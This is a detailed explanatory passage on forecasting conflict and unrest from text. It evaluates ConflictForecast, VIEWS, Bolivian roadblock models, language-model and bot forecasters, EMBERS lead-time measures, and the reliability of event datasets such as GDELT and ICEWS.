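Across all conflict onsets, four million news articles added no predictive power to three simple facts about past violence. In the hard cases, those facts were almost useless because every country had a similarly peaceful record, and all of the model's success came from the text. News text predicted conflict better than past violence did once a country had been at peace for about 30 months.

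A system can achieve an excellent average score without ever warning of a new war. Mueller and Rauh used a stricter test than many, because they left out months when fighting was already under way. On a test that includes those months, a model gets credit for predicting that a war will still be going on in four weeks.

An AUC of 0.79 is impressive for the hard cases, but onsets are so rare that most alerts would be wrong. A model with that AUC might, at a middling threshold, catch 70 per cent of onsets and raise an alert in 28 per cent of quiet months. At a base rate of 0.2 per cent, about one alert in 200 would be correct. The AUC is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.86.

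The loose definition also matters here, because one fatal terrorist attack in a peaceful country counts as a hard onset, although hardly anyone would call it the start of a war. Mueller and Rauh report very similar results for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths. This is reassuring, but for those outbreaks they also gave the model current deaths, and low-level violence strongly predicts worse violence.

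They tried adding other information, including the prices of 60 commodities and variables like those in Goldstone and colleagues' model, but none of it consistently improved forecasts based on text and past violence. This is surprising because commodity prices play a large part in research on the causes of war. However, a cause can be a poor predictor if it raises the risk only slightly, or in too many places at once.

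Mueller and Rauh's earlier paper, *Reading Between the Lines*, dealt with the same problem differently, by using only changes over time in the topics of news about each country. A model built this way does not score higher simply because Iraq is more dangerous than Iceland.

### ConflictForecast

Mueller and Rauh turned their method into ConflictForecast, a public website with monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 squares of land, each 55 kilometres across. The text comes from more than five million articles, about 70 per cent of them from BBC Monitor, and the model now uses 15 topics. The site forecasts any deadly violence, armed conflict (at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month) and the number of deaths, for the next three and twelve months. It does not try to predict invasions of one country by another.

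ConflictForecast publishes two forecasts for each country. The "text model" uses only the news, and the "best model" adds data on past violence. Mueller and colleagues evaluated both from 2010 to August 2023. For armed conflict within twelve months, the best model could catch half of all onsets with a precision above 80 per cent. For onsets after five years of peace, it caught about 20 per cent, with a precision of about 20 per cent.

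That is still much better than guessing, since the base rate was only a few per cent. But the figures are based on monthly forecasts that each cover a whole year, so a model can get credit for the same outbreak up to twelve times, and the figures do not mean that it predicted one in five new conflicts.

The text model did slightly better than the best model when the threshold was so high that only a handful of alerts remained. It was also better at predicting when violence would rise to a higher level in the next three months, catching 82 per cent of escalations compared with the best model's 71 per cent. But in the 21,344 country-months when violence stayed at about the same level, the text model wrongly predicted a change in 48 per cent (about 10,200), compared with 13 per cent (about 2,800) for the best model.

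Part of the text model's success may therefore come from predicting change so often. Mueller and colleagues recommend the best model to people who care about average accuracy, and the text model as an extra source of red flags. This is sensible advice for an analyst who has time to read up on each flagged country, but the flags would be a poor basis for automatic decisions.

### VIEWS and its competitions

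VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is the other major public system. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run it. It forecasts deaths each month for up to three years ahead. PRIO lists its inputs for the 2026 forecasts as past violence, socioeconomic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. News enters the system mainly through the event records, which coders compile largely from press reports.

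For 2026, VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. All five already had serious fighting. A ranking like this can help an aid agency divide its budget, but it doesn't address the hard problem of predicting where new conflict will break out.

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, states that the team recently rewrote the system's software and that the new version now produces all the public forecasts. The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, though PRIO rarely hears how.

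VIEWS has also run competitions that allow fairly direct comparisons of methods. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* concluded optimistically that models could beat a baseline. But Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, recall that most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places.

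Part of the problem with the first competition was that each team had to give a single number. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 per cent chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but a foreign ministry would want to know which it was facing. In the second competition, teams therefore had to give a range of outcomes and the probability of each. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 for the twelve months from July. ConflictForecast based its forecasts on past violence and its 15 news topics.

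PRIO reported that by February 2025, a benchmark called Conflictology was leading for both countries and small areas. It treats a place's recent death counts as the range of what could happen next, without using news or a theory of conflict. Two statistical models that also didn't use news topics were close behind for countries.

These were interim standings, and the competition ended later that year. They still suggest that any method may add little to what recent history already predicts, at least when the score covers every country and month. No deaths occurred in 87 per cent of country-months, so most of the score depends on places where nearly everyone correctly forecasts no deaths.

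Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, studied this effect using one of the entries, a set of tree-based models without news text. In tests on 2018 to 2023, the models almost always beat benchmarks based on past violence, but by tiny margins. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the monthly observations for small areas contained any deaths. The team simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that, with so many zeros, a small difference in score could reflect a considerable difference in skill. In countries and years with some violence, their models were clearly ahead.

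So a small overall gain doesn't prove that a model is useless, and the same is true of news text. News text adds almost nothing to average performance, but most of its value lies in rare cases that barely affect the average.

### Roadblocks in Bolivia

Researchers have also used news text to forecast over much shorter periods. Unions and political factions in Bolivia often block main roads, and in a July 2026 study Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti tried to forecast whether blockades would occur on each of the next seven days. They used the state road agency's records to identify when a social conflict had closed any of six major routes. They combined the routes into one national forecast because more than 90 per cent of headlines did not name the road.

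The study used only the headlines of 386,884 news items from 2020 to 2026, about 181 a day, from a Bolivian portal that collects stories from other outlets. A language model turned each headline into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for headlines with similar meanings. The researchers averaged the lists for each day, giving the most weight to headlines that reported a roadblock and less to announcements and strikes.

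They tested the forecasts on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026, training each model only on earlier days. Roads were blocked on about 41 per cent of them. The main results, with a last row calculated from that base rate, were:

| Model | AUC, 1 day | AUC, 7 days | Brier, 1 day | Brier, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal pattern | 0.628 | 0.604 | 0.247 | 0.258 |
| Headline embeddings alone | 0.514 | 0.438 | 0.243 | 0.255 |
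| Hybrid: season, news volume and embeddings | 0.677 | 0.578 | 0.220 | 0.239 |
| Past roadblocks alone | 0.704 | 0.606 | 0.223 | 0.252 |
| 41 per cent every day | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

These figures look contradictory. Adding text to the seasonal model cut the one-day Brier score by 11 per cent, but text alone ranked days barely better than chance. A model that used no news ranked days better than the hybrid but had worse Brier scores.

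The Brier score depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, while AUC depends only on their order. Suppose protesters block the roads on the first two of four days. A model that gives probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 puts the days in perfect order, for an AUC of 1, but its Brier score is a poor 0.34 because it gave high probabilities of roadblocks on the two quiet days. A model that gives 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 puts one pair in the wrong order, so its AUC is only 0.75, but its Brier score is better, at 0.215.

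The roadblock model ranked days well because a road blocked today is often still blocked tomorrow, but many of its probabilities were too close to 0 or 1. Forecasters can often correct this fault by rescaling the probabilities. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti rescaled the hybrid's probabilities but do not mention doing so for the roadblock model's, so the comparison of Brier scores is not quite fair. Even so, the two models scored almost the same one day ahead, and a near-identical version of the hybrid had a statistically clear advantage only from the third day on.

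It is harder to say why text helped the seasonal model when it was so weak alone. The same headline may mean different things at different times. News of a union's demands might matter in a season when roadblocks are common and mean little in December. A model needs the seasonal pattern as well as the headlines to make that distinction.

But the drop from 0.247 to 0.220 reflects more than embeddings, because the hybrid also used the daily volume of news and a more flexible type of model. A version without embeddings scored 0.231, more than half of the improvement, using the seasonal pattern, the volume of news and a single score for how closely the headlines concerned roadblocks. The study did not test the seasonal pattern on its own in the more flexible model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the news.

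The seasonal model was also a weak baseline. Forecasting 41 per cent every day would have scored 0.242, better than the seasonal model's 0.247. The hybrid improved on that constant forecast by about 9 per cent at one day ahead and 1 per cent at seven.

The headlines may have improved the forecasts partly by reporting roadblocks that were already in place. Reports of confirmed blockades had the heaviest weights, and the hybrid had no other direct information about whether the roads were blocked the day before. Testing whether text contains anything more would require adding it to a good model of past roadblocks. The study included one model with recent roadblocks as an input, but its AUC was 0.474, worse than guessing. The simpler model reached 0.704 from the same history, so the most likely explanation for the low score is a fault in how the researchers built or trained the other model.

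The longest quiet spell in the data lasted 41 days, in November and December 2024. The hybrid's one-day forecasts averaged 40 per cent during that spell and 48 per cent for days with roadblocks, compared with 34 and 53 per cent for the roadblock model. A haulage company planning tomorrow's deliveries would probably do better with the roadblock model. The hybrid's probabilities were slightly more reliable for planning several days ahead.

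### Asking a language model

Large language models let forecasters skip most of this preparation. Instead of reducing articles to topics or embeddings, a forecaster can ask a model such as GPT-4o in plain English how likely a conflict is to get worse. The training data for these models includes a large part of the public web, with a great deal of history and political analysis.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested how far this background takes them. She gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level. The test covered the most recent 30 months for 22 countries, or 660 cases, and the answer was yes in 132 of them. For comparison, she trained a logistic regression on eleven facts about the preceding month's violence, without telling it which country it was dealing with. The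 F1 scores were:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| Always answer yes | 0.333 |

Both language models tended to give a country the same answer every time, in effect sorting countries into dangerous and safe ones. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, the four countries with the most, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova measured press attention with GDELT, which has errors, but the gap was large, from about 0.3 articles per event in Myanmar to 64 in Israel.

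The models probably had little to rely on except a country's reputation, because a name and a date contain no news and most of the test period came after their training data ended. A human expert who had seen no news for two years would do the same. The regression had last month's deaths, so this part of the study compares a forecaster with current information to two without any.

Nemkova then added the number of violent events in each of the three previous months to the prompt, and the scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The models made poor use of the numbers. Even with these counts, they had less information than the regression, because the question was about deaths and they received only counts of events. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so the result is better evidence about this way of prompting than about what current models can do.

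A more promising approach is *retrieval*, in which a program searches for recent reports and adds them to the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) was designed to compare models with and without retrieved material, for regions including the Horn of Africa and the Middle East. The models had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and to estimate the number of deaths. Retrieval gives a model recent news, but its forecasts then depend on what the press has covered, and a search about Myanmar will find much less than one about Israel.

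Developers can also *fine-tune* a model by continuing its training on past cases and their outcomes. The model might learn, for example, that three months of rising violence matter more than a country's name. Fine-tuning is harder for outbreaks after a long peace because there are few examples. If nearly 90 per cent of Mueller and Rauh's 2,112 onsets came within two years of earlier violence, three decades of data contain at most a few hundred that followed a longer peace.

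### When the training data contains the outcome

Suppose a researcher tests whether a language model could have predicted the war in Sudan, which began on 15 April 2023, by asking it in 2026 for the probability of heavy fighting in Khartoum that April. The model answers 90 per cent, but it may be drawing on the thousands of articles about the war in its training data rather than forecasting. Telling the model to pretend that it is still March 2023 does not remove those articles from its training.

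Researchers call this *contamination*. It is a much smaller problem for topic models, because Mueller and Rauh could re-estimate theirs for each month without using any later text. Retraining a large language model that often would cost far too much. Retrieval and fine-tuning can make contamination worse. A search limited to March 2023 may return a page updated in May, and fine-tuning on a list of past conflicts can teach a model the outcomes it will later be tested on.

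Testing a model only on events after its training data ends may not fully solve this problem. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) notes that developers' stated cutoff dates can be inaccurate and that later rounds of training can add newer information. New wars are also rare, so this approach yields few test cases. At the rate in Goldstone and colleagues' data, about three onsets of instability a year, a researcher who waited two years would have about six cases.

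Retrospective tests can overstate how well a language model forecasts. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation. Simulated past forecasts did about as well as standard benchmarks, but forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and out of date. There is no reason to expect retrospective tests to be more reliable for conflict, since the press covers it at least as heavily as inflation.

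The ForecastBench benchmark avoids contamination by asking only about future events. It collects new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets, and scores the answers once the outcomes are known.

### Forecasting agents

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs live forecasting tournaments for *agents*, or bots. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it carry out several steps by itself. It might search for news, look up how often similar events have happened, produce several forecasts and average them. The questions cover geopolitics, economics, sport and technology, so the results give some evidence about forecasting in general but only a little about forecasting unrest.

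Professional human forecasters have stayed ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of four comparisons between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots, where a score below zero means that the bots did worse:

| Period | Bots' score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
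| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots did not catch up with the professionals over that year, although the language models behind them improved. The gap appeared to widen, but this may mean little because the bots' opponents and the questions changed from round to round. The professionals also won the 99-question contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring results*. Each question stayed open for only an hour and a half, which left little time to copy other people's forecasts.

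Bots can look much stronger against ordinary users, depending on which users are counted. In a tournament in spring 2026, a bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search service would have come 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3 per cent. But most of those people answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot would also have come 33rd, slightly below the middle.

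The choice of language model no longer explains most of the difference in performance between forecasting bots. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament, and its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that once everybody uses a leading model, the program built around it matters much more. The choice of sources therefore matters to a ministry that wants warnings of unrest. A bot that searches only the English-language press would probably have found little about a roadblock in Bolivia until it had already stopped traffic.

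## What lead time measures

Researchers measure lead time to several dates, so two systems with an average lead time of four days may give people very different amounts of warning. If developers count the days until a newspaper reports a roadblock, a program can have a positive lead time even when it detects the roadblock only after traffic has stopped.

### Four dates

Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish four dates for each alert and the event that matches it. For the protest in Quito, they were:

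| Date | Quito protest |
|---|---|
| Forecast date, when EMBERS sent the alert | 27 December 2013 |
| Predicted date, when the protest was supposed to happen | 4 January 2014 |
| Event date, when the protest happened | 2 January 2014 |
| Reported date, when a newspaper covered it | 5 January 2014 |

The official lead time in EMBERS runs from the forecast date $F$ to the reported date $R$. Somebody in Quito would care more about the *notice*, which runs from the forecast date to the event date $E$. The date error is the gap between the event date and the predicted date $P$:

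$$R-F=9\text{ days}\qquad E-F=6\text{ days}\qquad |E-P|=2\text{ days}$$

The lead time is three days longer than the notice because the newspaper took three days to report the protest. If it had reported the protest the next morning, the same alert would have had a lead time of seven days.

An alert could match a protest as long as EMBERS sent it before the protest was reported. If EMBERS had sent the Quito alert on 3 January, the day after the protest, the alert would still have counted as a success, with a lead time of two days but a notice of minus one day.

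This rule is reasonable in that the programme's stated aim was to "beat the news", and the alert would have told an analyst in Washington who relied on newspapers about the protest two days sooner. But nobody in Quito could have used such an alert to prepare. Lead times calculated this way combine forecasts with detections, and readers cannot convert them into advance notice of events without the average reporting delay.

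### Why EMBERS easily met its target

IARPA set the EMBERS team a target for average lead time in each of the programme's three years. Muthiah and colleagues report the results:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| Achieved | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days |

They say that lead time was, to their surprise, the easiest target to meet. They had more trouble with the four-point quality score, which was 3.4 at month 36 against a target of 3.5.

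They attribute this to organisers sometimes planning a protest several weeks ahead. Shukla and Sanghvi similarly say that organisers in India usually announce protests early to attract a large crowd. The scoring rule also helped, because an alert sent on the day of a protest would have met the first year's target if a newspaper reported the protest the next morning.

Planned protests probably explain only part of the result. The team set the history-based model, which repeated frequent patterns from the recent past, to issue its alerts two weeks ahead. If pensioners march every Wednesday, such a model could just as easily issue its alerts a year ahead.

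Ramakrishnan and colleagues give an average lead time of 8.88 days for the whole system in one month of the programme's second year. The component that used announcements averaged only about four days in March 2014, and the word-count and cascade models forecast just the next day. If alerts based on announcements came four days ahead and alerts based on past events came fourteen days ahead, almost half of the matched alerts would have had to be based on past events to produce an average of 8.88. This calculation is rough because the months may differ, but it suggests that much of the lead time came from forecasts based on past events rather than from recent posts.

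HRL Laboratories, another contractor in the programme, built a system that read announcements on Twitter and Tumblr. Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) report in *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* that the system's 6,596 forecasts had an average lead time of 3.81 days, almost the same as the EMBERS figure for month 12. But the HRL average appears to cover every forecast, including those that matched no protest. Those forecasts have no event date or reported date, so the team probably measured lead time to the predicted date. For example, on 5 March the system picked up a march about the oil company Pemex planned for 18 March in Mexico City, a lead time of 13 days.

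The HRL team compared 2,596 forecasts from the second half of 2013 with news reports, and fewer than half (1,192) matched a protest on the exact date and within 100 kilometres. The two averages of almost four days therefore measure quite different things. One is the time until a newspaper report and covers only successful forecasts, while the other seems to be the time until the predicted date and to cover failed forecasts as well.

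More recent studies often avoid this problem by fixing how far ahead they forecast. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, for example, used their hybrid model to forecast Bolivian roadblocks for 12 to 18 June 2026. The model gave a probability above 70 per cent for 13 and 14 June, compared with 19 and 15 per cent from the seasonal pattern alone. The forecast for 13 June had a lead time of two days, regardless of when a newspaper might report a roadblock.

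### Missed protests and the average

The EMBERS averages cover only alerts that matched an event. A protest the system missed had no warning, but it does not lower the average.

Suppose a city has ten protests. A program forecasts five of them 14 days ahead from announcements, and the other five, which are spontaneous, one day ahead. Its average lead time is 7.5 days. If the developers switch off the part that forecasts spontaneous protests, the average rises to 14 days, although half of the protests now come without warning.

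Counting each missed protest as zero days corrects the average lead time, and is the same as multiplying the average by the recall. For the month with an average of 8.88 days, recall was 0.82, so the corrected figure is about 7.3 days. The correction is larger in Colombia, where recall was 0.59 and the average falls from 7.85 to 4.6 days. Brazil's average stays at 11.82 days because EMBERS matched every recorded protest there, but 55 per cent of its Brazilian alerts matched no recorded protest.

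A single average also doesn't show the difference between planned and spontaneous protests. EMBERS forecast the rise in Mexican protests over the 43 missing students about three days ahead, and the clashes near the stadium in Fortaleza one day ahead. Sudden waves of unrest came with much less warning than the official averages suggest.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that forecast quality fell at first as lead time increased, but then rose again. They attribute the rise to Facebook event pages and similar sources, where organisers give an exact date and place well in advance. So the alerts with long lead times mostly concerned protests that were easier to forecast, and EMBERS could not have achieved the same quality for other protests simply by issuing its alerts earlier.

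### Social media compared with news

Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS with only one kind of source at a time. The changes below are relative to the full system, and the last column, calculated from the other two, counts missed protests as zero days:

| Sources used | Lead time | Recall | Lead time, counting missed protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media only | −55% | −14% | −61% |
| News and blogs only | +30% | −33% | −13% |

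EMBERS gave more warning on average without social media, most likely because social media mainly helped it to catch protests at short notice. Without social media, it missed many of these protests, so the average for the remaining ones went up. When missed protests count as zero warning, news and blogs alone give 13 per cent less warning than the full system.

News and blogs still did far better than social media on this measure. Muthiah and colleagues explain that people use social media for daily chatter, while calls to protest often appear in traditional media. This was true of Latin America in the early 2010s but may no longer be true. The organisers of Italia in Piazza, for instance, set up their Instagram page less than two weeks before their marches in October 2026 and did most of their organising in chat groups.

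The percentages are also fairly rough. In the same test, using only news and blogs supposedly raised precision by 79 per cent. This is possible only if the full system's precision was at most 56 per cent, lower than in any of the three official annual results. The test probably covered a different period or a different version of EMBERS.

### Riots and the next few hours

On 7 August 2011 rioting reached Enfield in north London, a day after it had begun in nearby Tottenham. *Can we predict a riot?* (Alsaedi, Burnap and Rana, 2017) used a program to detect incidents in 1.6 million tweets from that week. The program discarded posts that did not concern an event, grouped similar posts and picked one to represent each group. For Enfield, the researchers compared the times of these posts with the times at which the police had recorded similar information. The posts were 23 minutes earlier on average,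 and later only twice, by 10 minutes each time.

This lead time is measured against police records, as the EMBERS lead time is measured against newspapers. The largest gap was 72 minutes, for the first disorder. At 15:37 somebody posted that there was a fire in Enfield and people had smashed up a shop, and at 16:49 the police recorded a call about people breaking into shops. Cardiff University's press release *Detecting riots with Twitter* puts the gap at 1 hour and 23 minutes. The police could have responded sooner if they had seen the post, but it gave no advance warning of the riot, which had already started.

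Some of the comparisons are less meaningful. At 17:39 a resident posted that nine or ten police vans had just driven past, and at 17:45 the police recorded the arrival of their first specialist riot unit. This counts as a six-minute lead for Twitter, but the post described police movements that the police presumably already knew about.

Only the rumours gave much warning. At 13:19 the program picked up a post saying that the riot would start at four, more than two hours before the first reports of violence. The researchers compare this post with a police entry from 14:15 about groups planning to meet in Enfield at 4 pm. But the police had already recorded at 13:06 that people were sending messages to meet in the town centre at 4 pm, so the post gave the police no new information about when to expect trouble.

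A live system might also have done worse. The researchers bought the tweets later and selected them by hashtags such as "#enfieldriots", which nobody could have searched for until people started using them. Alsaedi and colleagues accept that their results do not necessarily make it possible to "predict a riot".

Later research has looked for warning signs that appear longer before unrest begins. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025) maps online communities connected to Patriotic Alternative, a British neo-Nazi group founded in 2019. When a member of one community shares a post from another, the other members learn of the second community and can visit it. Many such links were in place before the riots of summer 2024. They may help show where a rumour could spread, but nobody could have used them to predict that a knife attack would kill three girls in Southport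 on 29 July, or that riots would begin the next day.

### Conflict forecasts for months ahead

Forecasts of armed conflict give much more warning but are vague about dates. ICEWS made its forecasts by country and month, and ConflictForecast covers the next three and twelve months. Some forecasts of unrest are made just as far ahead. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti describe a study in which Hlatshwayo and Redl used decision trees to predict unrest a year in advance. Besides past unrest, the most reliable predictors were food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones.

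If a model correctly warns that a conflict will break out within twelve months, the notice may be anywhere from one day to almost a year. If the outbreak is equally likely at any time during the year, the average notice is six months, but one outbreak in twelve comes within the first month. An aid agency can still use the forecast to decide where to keep supplies, but the forecast's timing is too imprecise for an embassy to decide when to evacuate its staff.

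### Usable lead time

Even an exact count of the notice overstates how much warning people have, because they need time to check an alert and then to do something about it. A more practical measure is *usable lead time*:

$$U=(E-F)-V-A$$

Here $E-F$ is the notice, $V$ is the time it takes to verify the alert, and $A$ is the time it takes to act. If $U$ is negative, the warning came too late for that response.

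In Enfield, for example, the police first recorded the plan to meet at 13:06, and the first posts about violence appeared at 15:37, so they had about two and a half hours' notice. Their first specialist riot unit arrived at 17:45, more than four and a half hours after the first warning, so the usable lead time was about minus two hours. Some of the delay may have come from a decision to wait. Either way, the program's earliest post about Enfield, at 13:02, would have given the police only four more minutes.

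Moving officers around a whole country takes longer. HMICFRS's *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder* (2024) examined how prepared the police were for that summer's riots. According to Professional Security's *midsummer riots report*, police leaders admitted to the inspectors that national mobilisation should have come sooner. It came no earlier than 2 August, three days after the riots began. The inspectors also suggested that the police had underestimated the risk, given the disorder at hotels for asylum seekers in 2023. Detecting each new riot 23 minutes sooner would have done little about either problem.

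The same alert can be early enough for one user and too late for another. The HRL team mentions shipping companies that might divert freight from a port, and governments that might postpone a diplomatic visit. An official can postpone a visit in an afternoon, but a ship already on its way may need days to reach another port.

EMBERS issued about 40 alerts a day, so an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each would have needed ten hours to check them all. Verification time also depends on the type of signal. Announcements are the easiest to check because the analyst can read the original post, whereas a forecast based on word counts from millions of posts has no single post to check. On 1 March 2013, the HRL system started with 144,167 tweets containing protest words. Only 1,512 of them also mentioned a future date, and the program could work out a location for 36 of those, few enough for one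 person to read.

Usable lead time can't be calculated until the event has happened. Before then, users have only the predicted date. An embassy that responded to the Quito alert by closing only on the predicted date, 4 January, would have been open on the day of the protest. EMBERS counted an alert as correct if the protest took place within seven days of the predicted date. To allow for an error of that size, the embassy would have had to be ready by 28 December, which would have given it one day after receiving the alert instead of the official lead time of nine.

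The table below lists typical lead times for the main kinds of signal. The figures are not all comparable, so the third column shows what each one measures.

| Signal | Typical notice | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about a riot under way | None | Posts were 23 minutes ahead of police records on average | Alsaedi and colleagues |
| Rumours of when a riot will start | Just over 2 hours | Time to the first posts about violence, in one case | Alsaedi and colleagues |
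| Protest words and activity cascades | 1 day | Fixed horizon | Korkmaz and colleagues; Cadena and colleagues |
| Headlines about roadblocks | 1 to 7 days, with little skill by the seventh | Fixed horizon | Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti |
| Announcements of protests | About 4 days, sometimes several weeks | Probably time to the predicted date | Compton and colleagues; Muthiah and colleagues |
| Searches for protest words | About 1 week | Fixed horizon | Qi and colleagues |
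| Protests that recur regularly | 2 weeks | Interval chosen by the developers | Ramakrishnan and colleagues |
| News topics and past violence | Up to 3 or 12 months | Period in which a conflict may begin | Mueller and colleagues |
| Food prices, mobile phones and past unrest | 1 year | Fixed horizon | Hlatshwayo and Redl, described by Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti |
| Links between extremist communities | No date | Lasting risk | *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* |

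## Errors in event records and online data

Lead times, precision and recall all depend on a list of events and a sample of online posts, and both contain errors. If newspapers ignore a march in a small town, the list will not include it, and if the marchers organised it on WhatsApp, a forecaster will not find their messages.

### Records that people compile

MITRE compiled the Gold Standard Report, its list of protests for EMBERS, from newspapers. ACLED's researchers also use reports from local partner organisations. In the United States, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Jeremy Pressman founded in 2017, also uses social media posts and tips from the public. It gives low and high estimates of crowd size.

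Every such list misses events that its sources miss. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this. In one study, Davenport and Ball compared three records of violence in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995. Newspapers mostly covered the cities, human rights groups concentrated on events with many deaths, and eyewitness interviews mostly covered rural areas. In another, Weidmann checked press-based records from Afghanistan against military reports. They were fairly reliable about the district and the number of deaths, but much less so about the exact location. A correct forecast for a particular village may therefore not match the record.

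Some differences between records come from definitions. For 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths from political violence in Mexico, and UCDP recorded 28. Gangs did most of the killing, often anonymously, and UCDP counts only killings by known groups. Both figures can be correct under their own rules, but a model trained on one record would perform very poorly when tested against the other.

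### Records that software compiles

GDELT and ICEWS could cover the whole world because they used software to read the news. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) explains that such programs look for a subject, a verb and an object in each sentence and assign the action to a category. If a newspaper writes that John Kerry complained about Russia's support for Syria's president, the program records that the US government disapproved of the Russian government.

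A program that reads one sentence at a time can easily mistake an article about an old massacre for news of a new one. It can also take words too literally. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) gives the example of a prime minister who "attacked" an opponent in a debate, which a program might code as physical violence. In June 2019, ICEWS recorded 25 fights "with artillery and tanks" between the United States and Iran in Washington, D.C., because newspapers had written about a war of words.

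Wang and colleagues, who included the leader of the EMBERS project, compared four records of protests: the automated systems GDELT and ICEWS, MITRE's list, and SPEED, a University of Illinois database that combined software with human coders. SPEED matched ICEWS on 10.3 per cent of protests and GDELT on 17.2 per cent, although a match required only that both records list a protest on the same day.

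Low agreement does not by itself mean that the records are false. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests and two perfectly accurate lists each contain 100 of them, chosen at random. On average the lists will share only ten protests. If list A contains $n_A$ protests, list B contains $n_B$ and they share $m$, the total can be estimated as

$$N\approx\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{100\times100}{10}=1{,}000$$

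This formula usually gives too low a total, because newspapers tend to cover the same large protests. But it shows that two lists can differ on most events simply because each misses so many.

The daily counts did not match well either. Across Latin America, the average correlation with MITRE's list was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, so either system's counts explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in MITRE's. Agreement was better for weekly and monthly totals and during large waves of protest, such as the rise in Venezuelan protests in early 2014, which both automated systems clearly showed. The systems were therefore more useful for following a national wave than for checking whether a protest took place in a given city on a given day.

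Wang and colleagues also checked whether GDELT's protests had really happened, by following its links to the original articles:

| GDELT protest records up to 2 July 2014 | Number |
|---|---|
| All records | 431,549 |
| Records with a working link | 344,481 |
| Left after removing duplicates, old events and articles that were probably not about protests | 113,932 |
| Of these, classified as actual protests (49.5%) | about 56,400 |

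They concluded that 21 per cent of GDELT's valid links indicated a true protest. The numbers in the table give about 16 per cent, so they may have counted the links differently. In *Study*, a university news article about the research, Singer reported that only 21 per cent of GDELT's events "referred to real protests". This makes GDELT sound worse than it was, because the other 79 per cent included repeated records of real protests. Still, half of the records left after filtering did not describe an actual protest.

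ICEWS did better. About 80 per cent of its records that contained protest keywords were about protests, and fewer than 20 per cent were duplicates.

GDELT is still running, and the GDELT Project (2026) describes rapidly growing demand for its data. POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, uses machine learning instead of fixed word lists. According to the *POLECAT Documentation*, it covers events since 2018 and draws on more than a thousand news sources in seven languages. However, it relies on machine translation, and *Measurement of event data from text* warns that such translation loses information, especially in languages with little training data.

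POLECAT's records are also often incomplete. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) could use only about 556,000 of 2.23 million records, because the others did not name enough participants to show who did what to whom. Some of the excluded records may describe real protests, since a crowd does not always have a clear target, but they are of little use for determining who marched against whom.

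### Language models as coders

A language model can read the whole article and follow written instructions, so it might avoid many of these mistakes. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, using POLECAT's event categories. Under these categories, an activist who announces a hunger strike "threatens", one who carries it out "protests", and one who ends it after negotiations "yields". Early warning depends on separating announcements from events, because a coder that confuses them will record protests that have not happened yet and may never happen.

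Four small open models sorted 1,033 examples into 15 categories. With only the category names, their F1 score averaged across the categories was 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. An older system with hand-written rules for this task scored 0.824.

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the categories in the instructions without changing their content, and 21.2 per cent of the answers changed. This is a problem for any dataset that runs for years, because rearranging the instructions partway through might by itself change the number of recorded protests.

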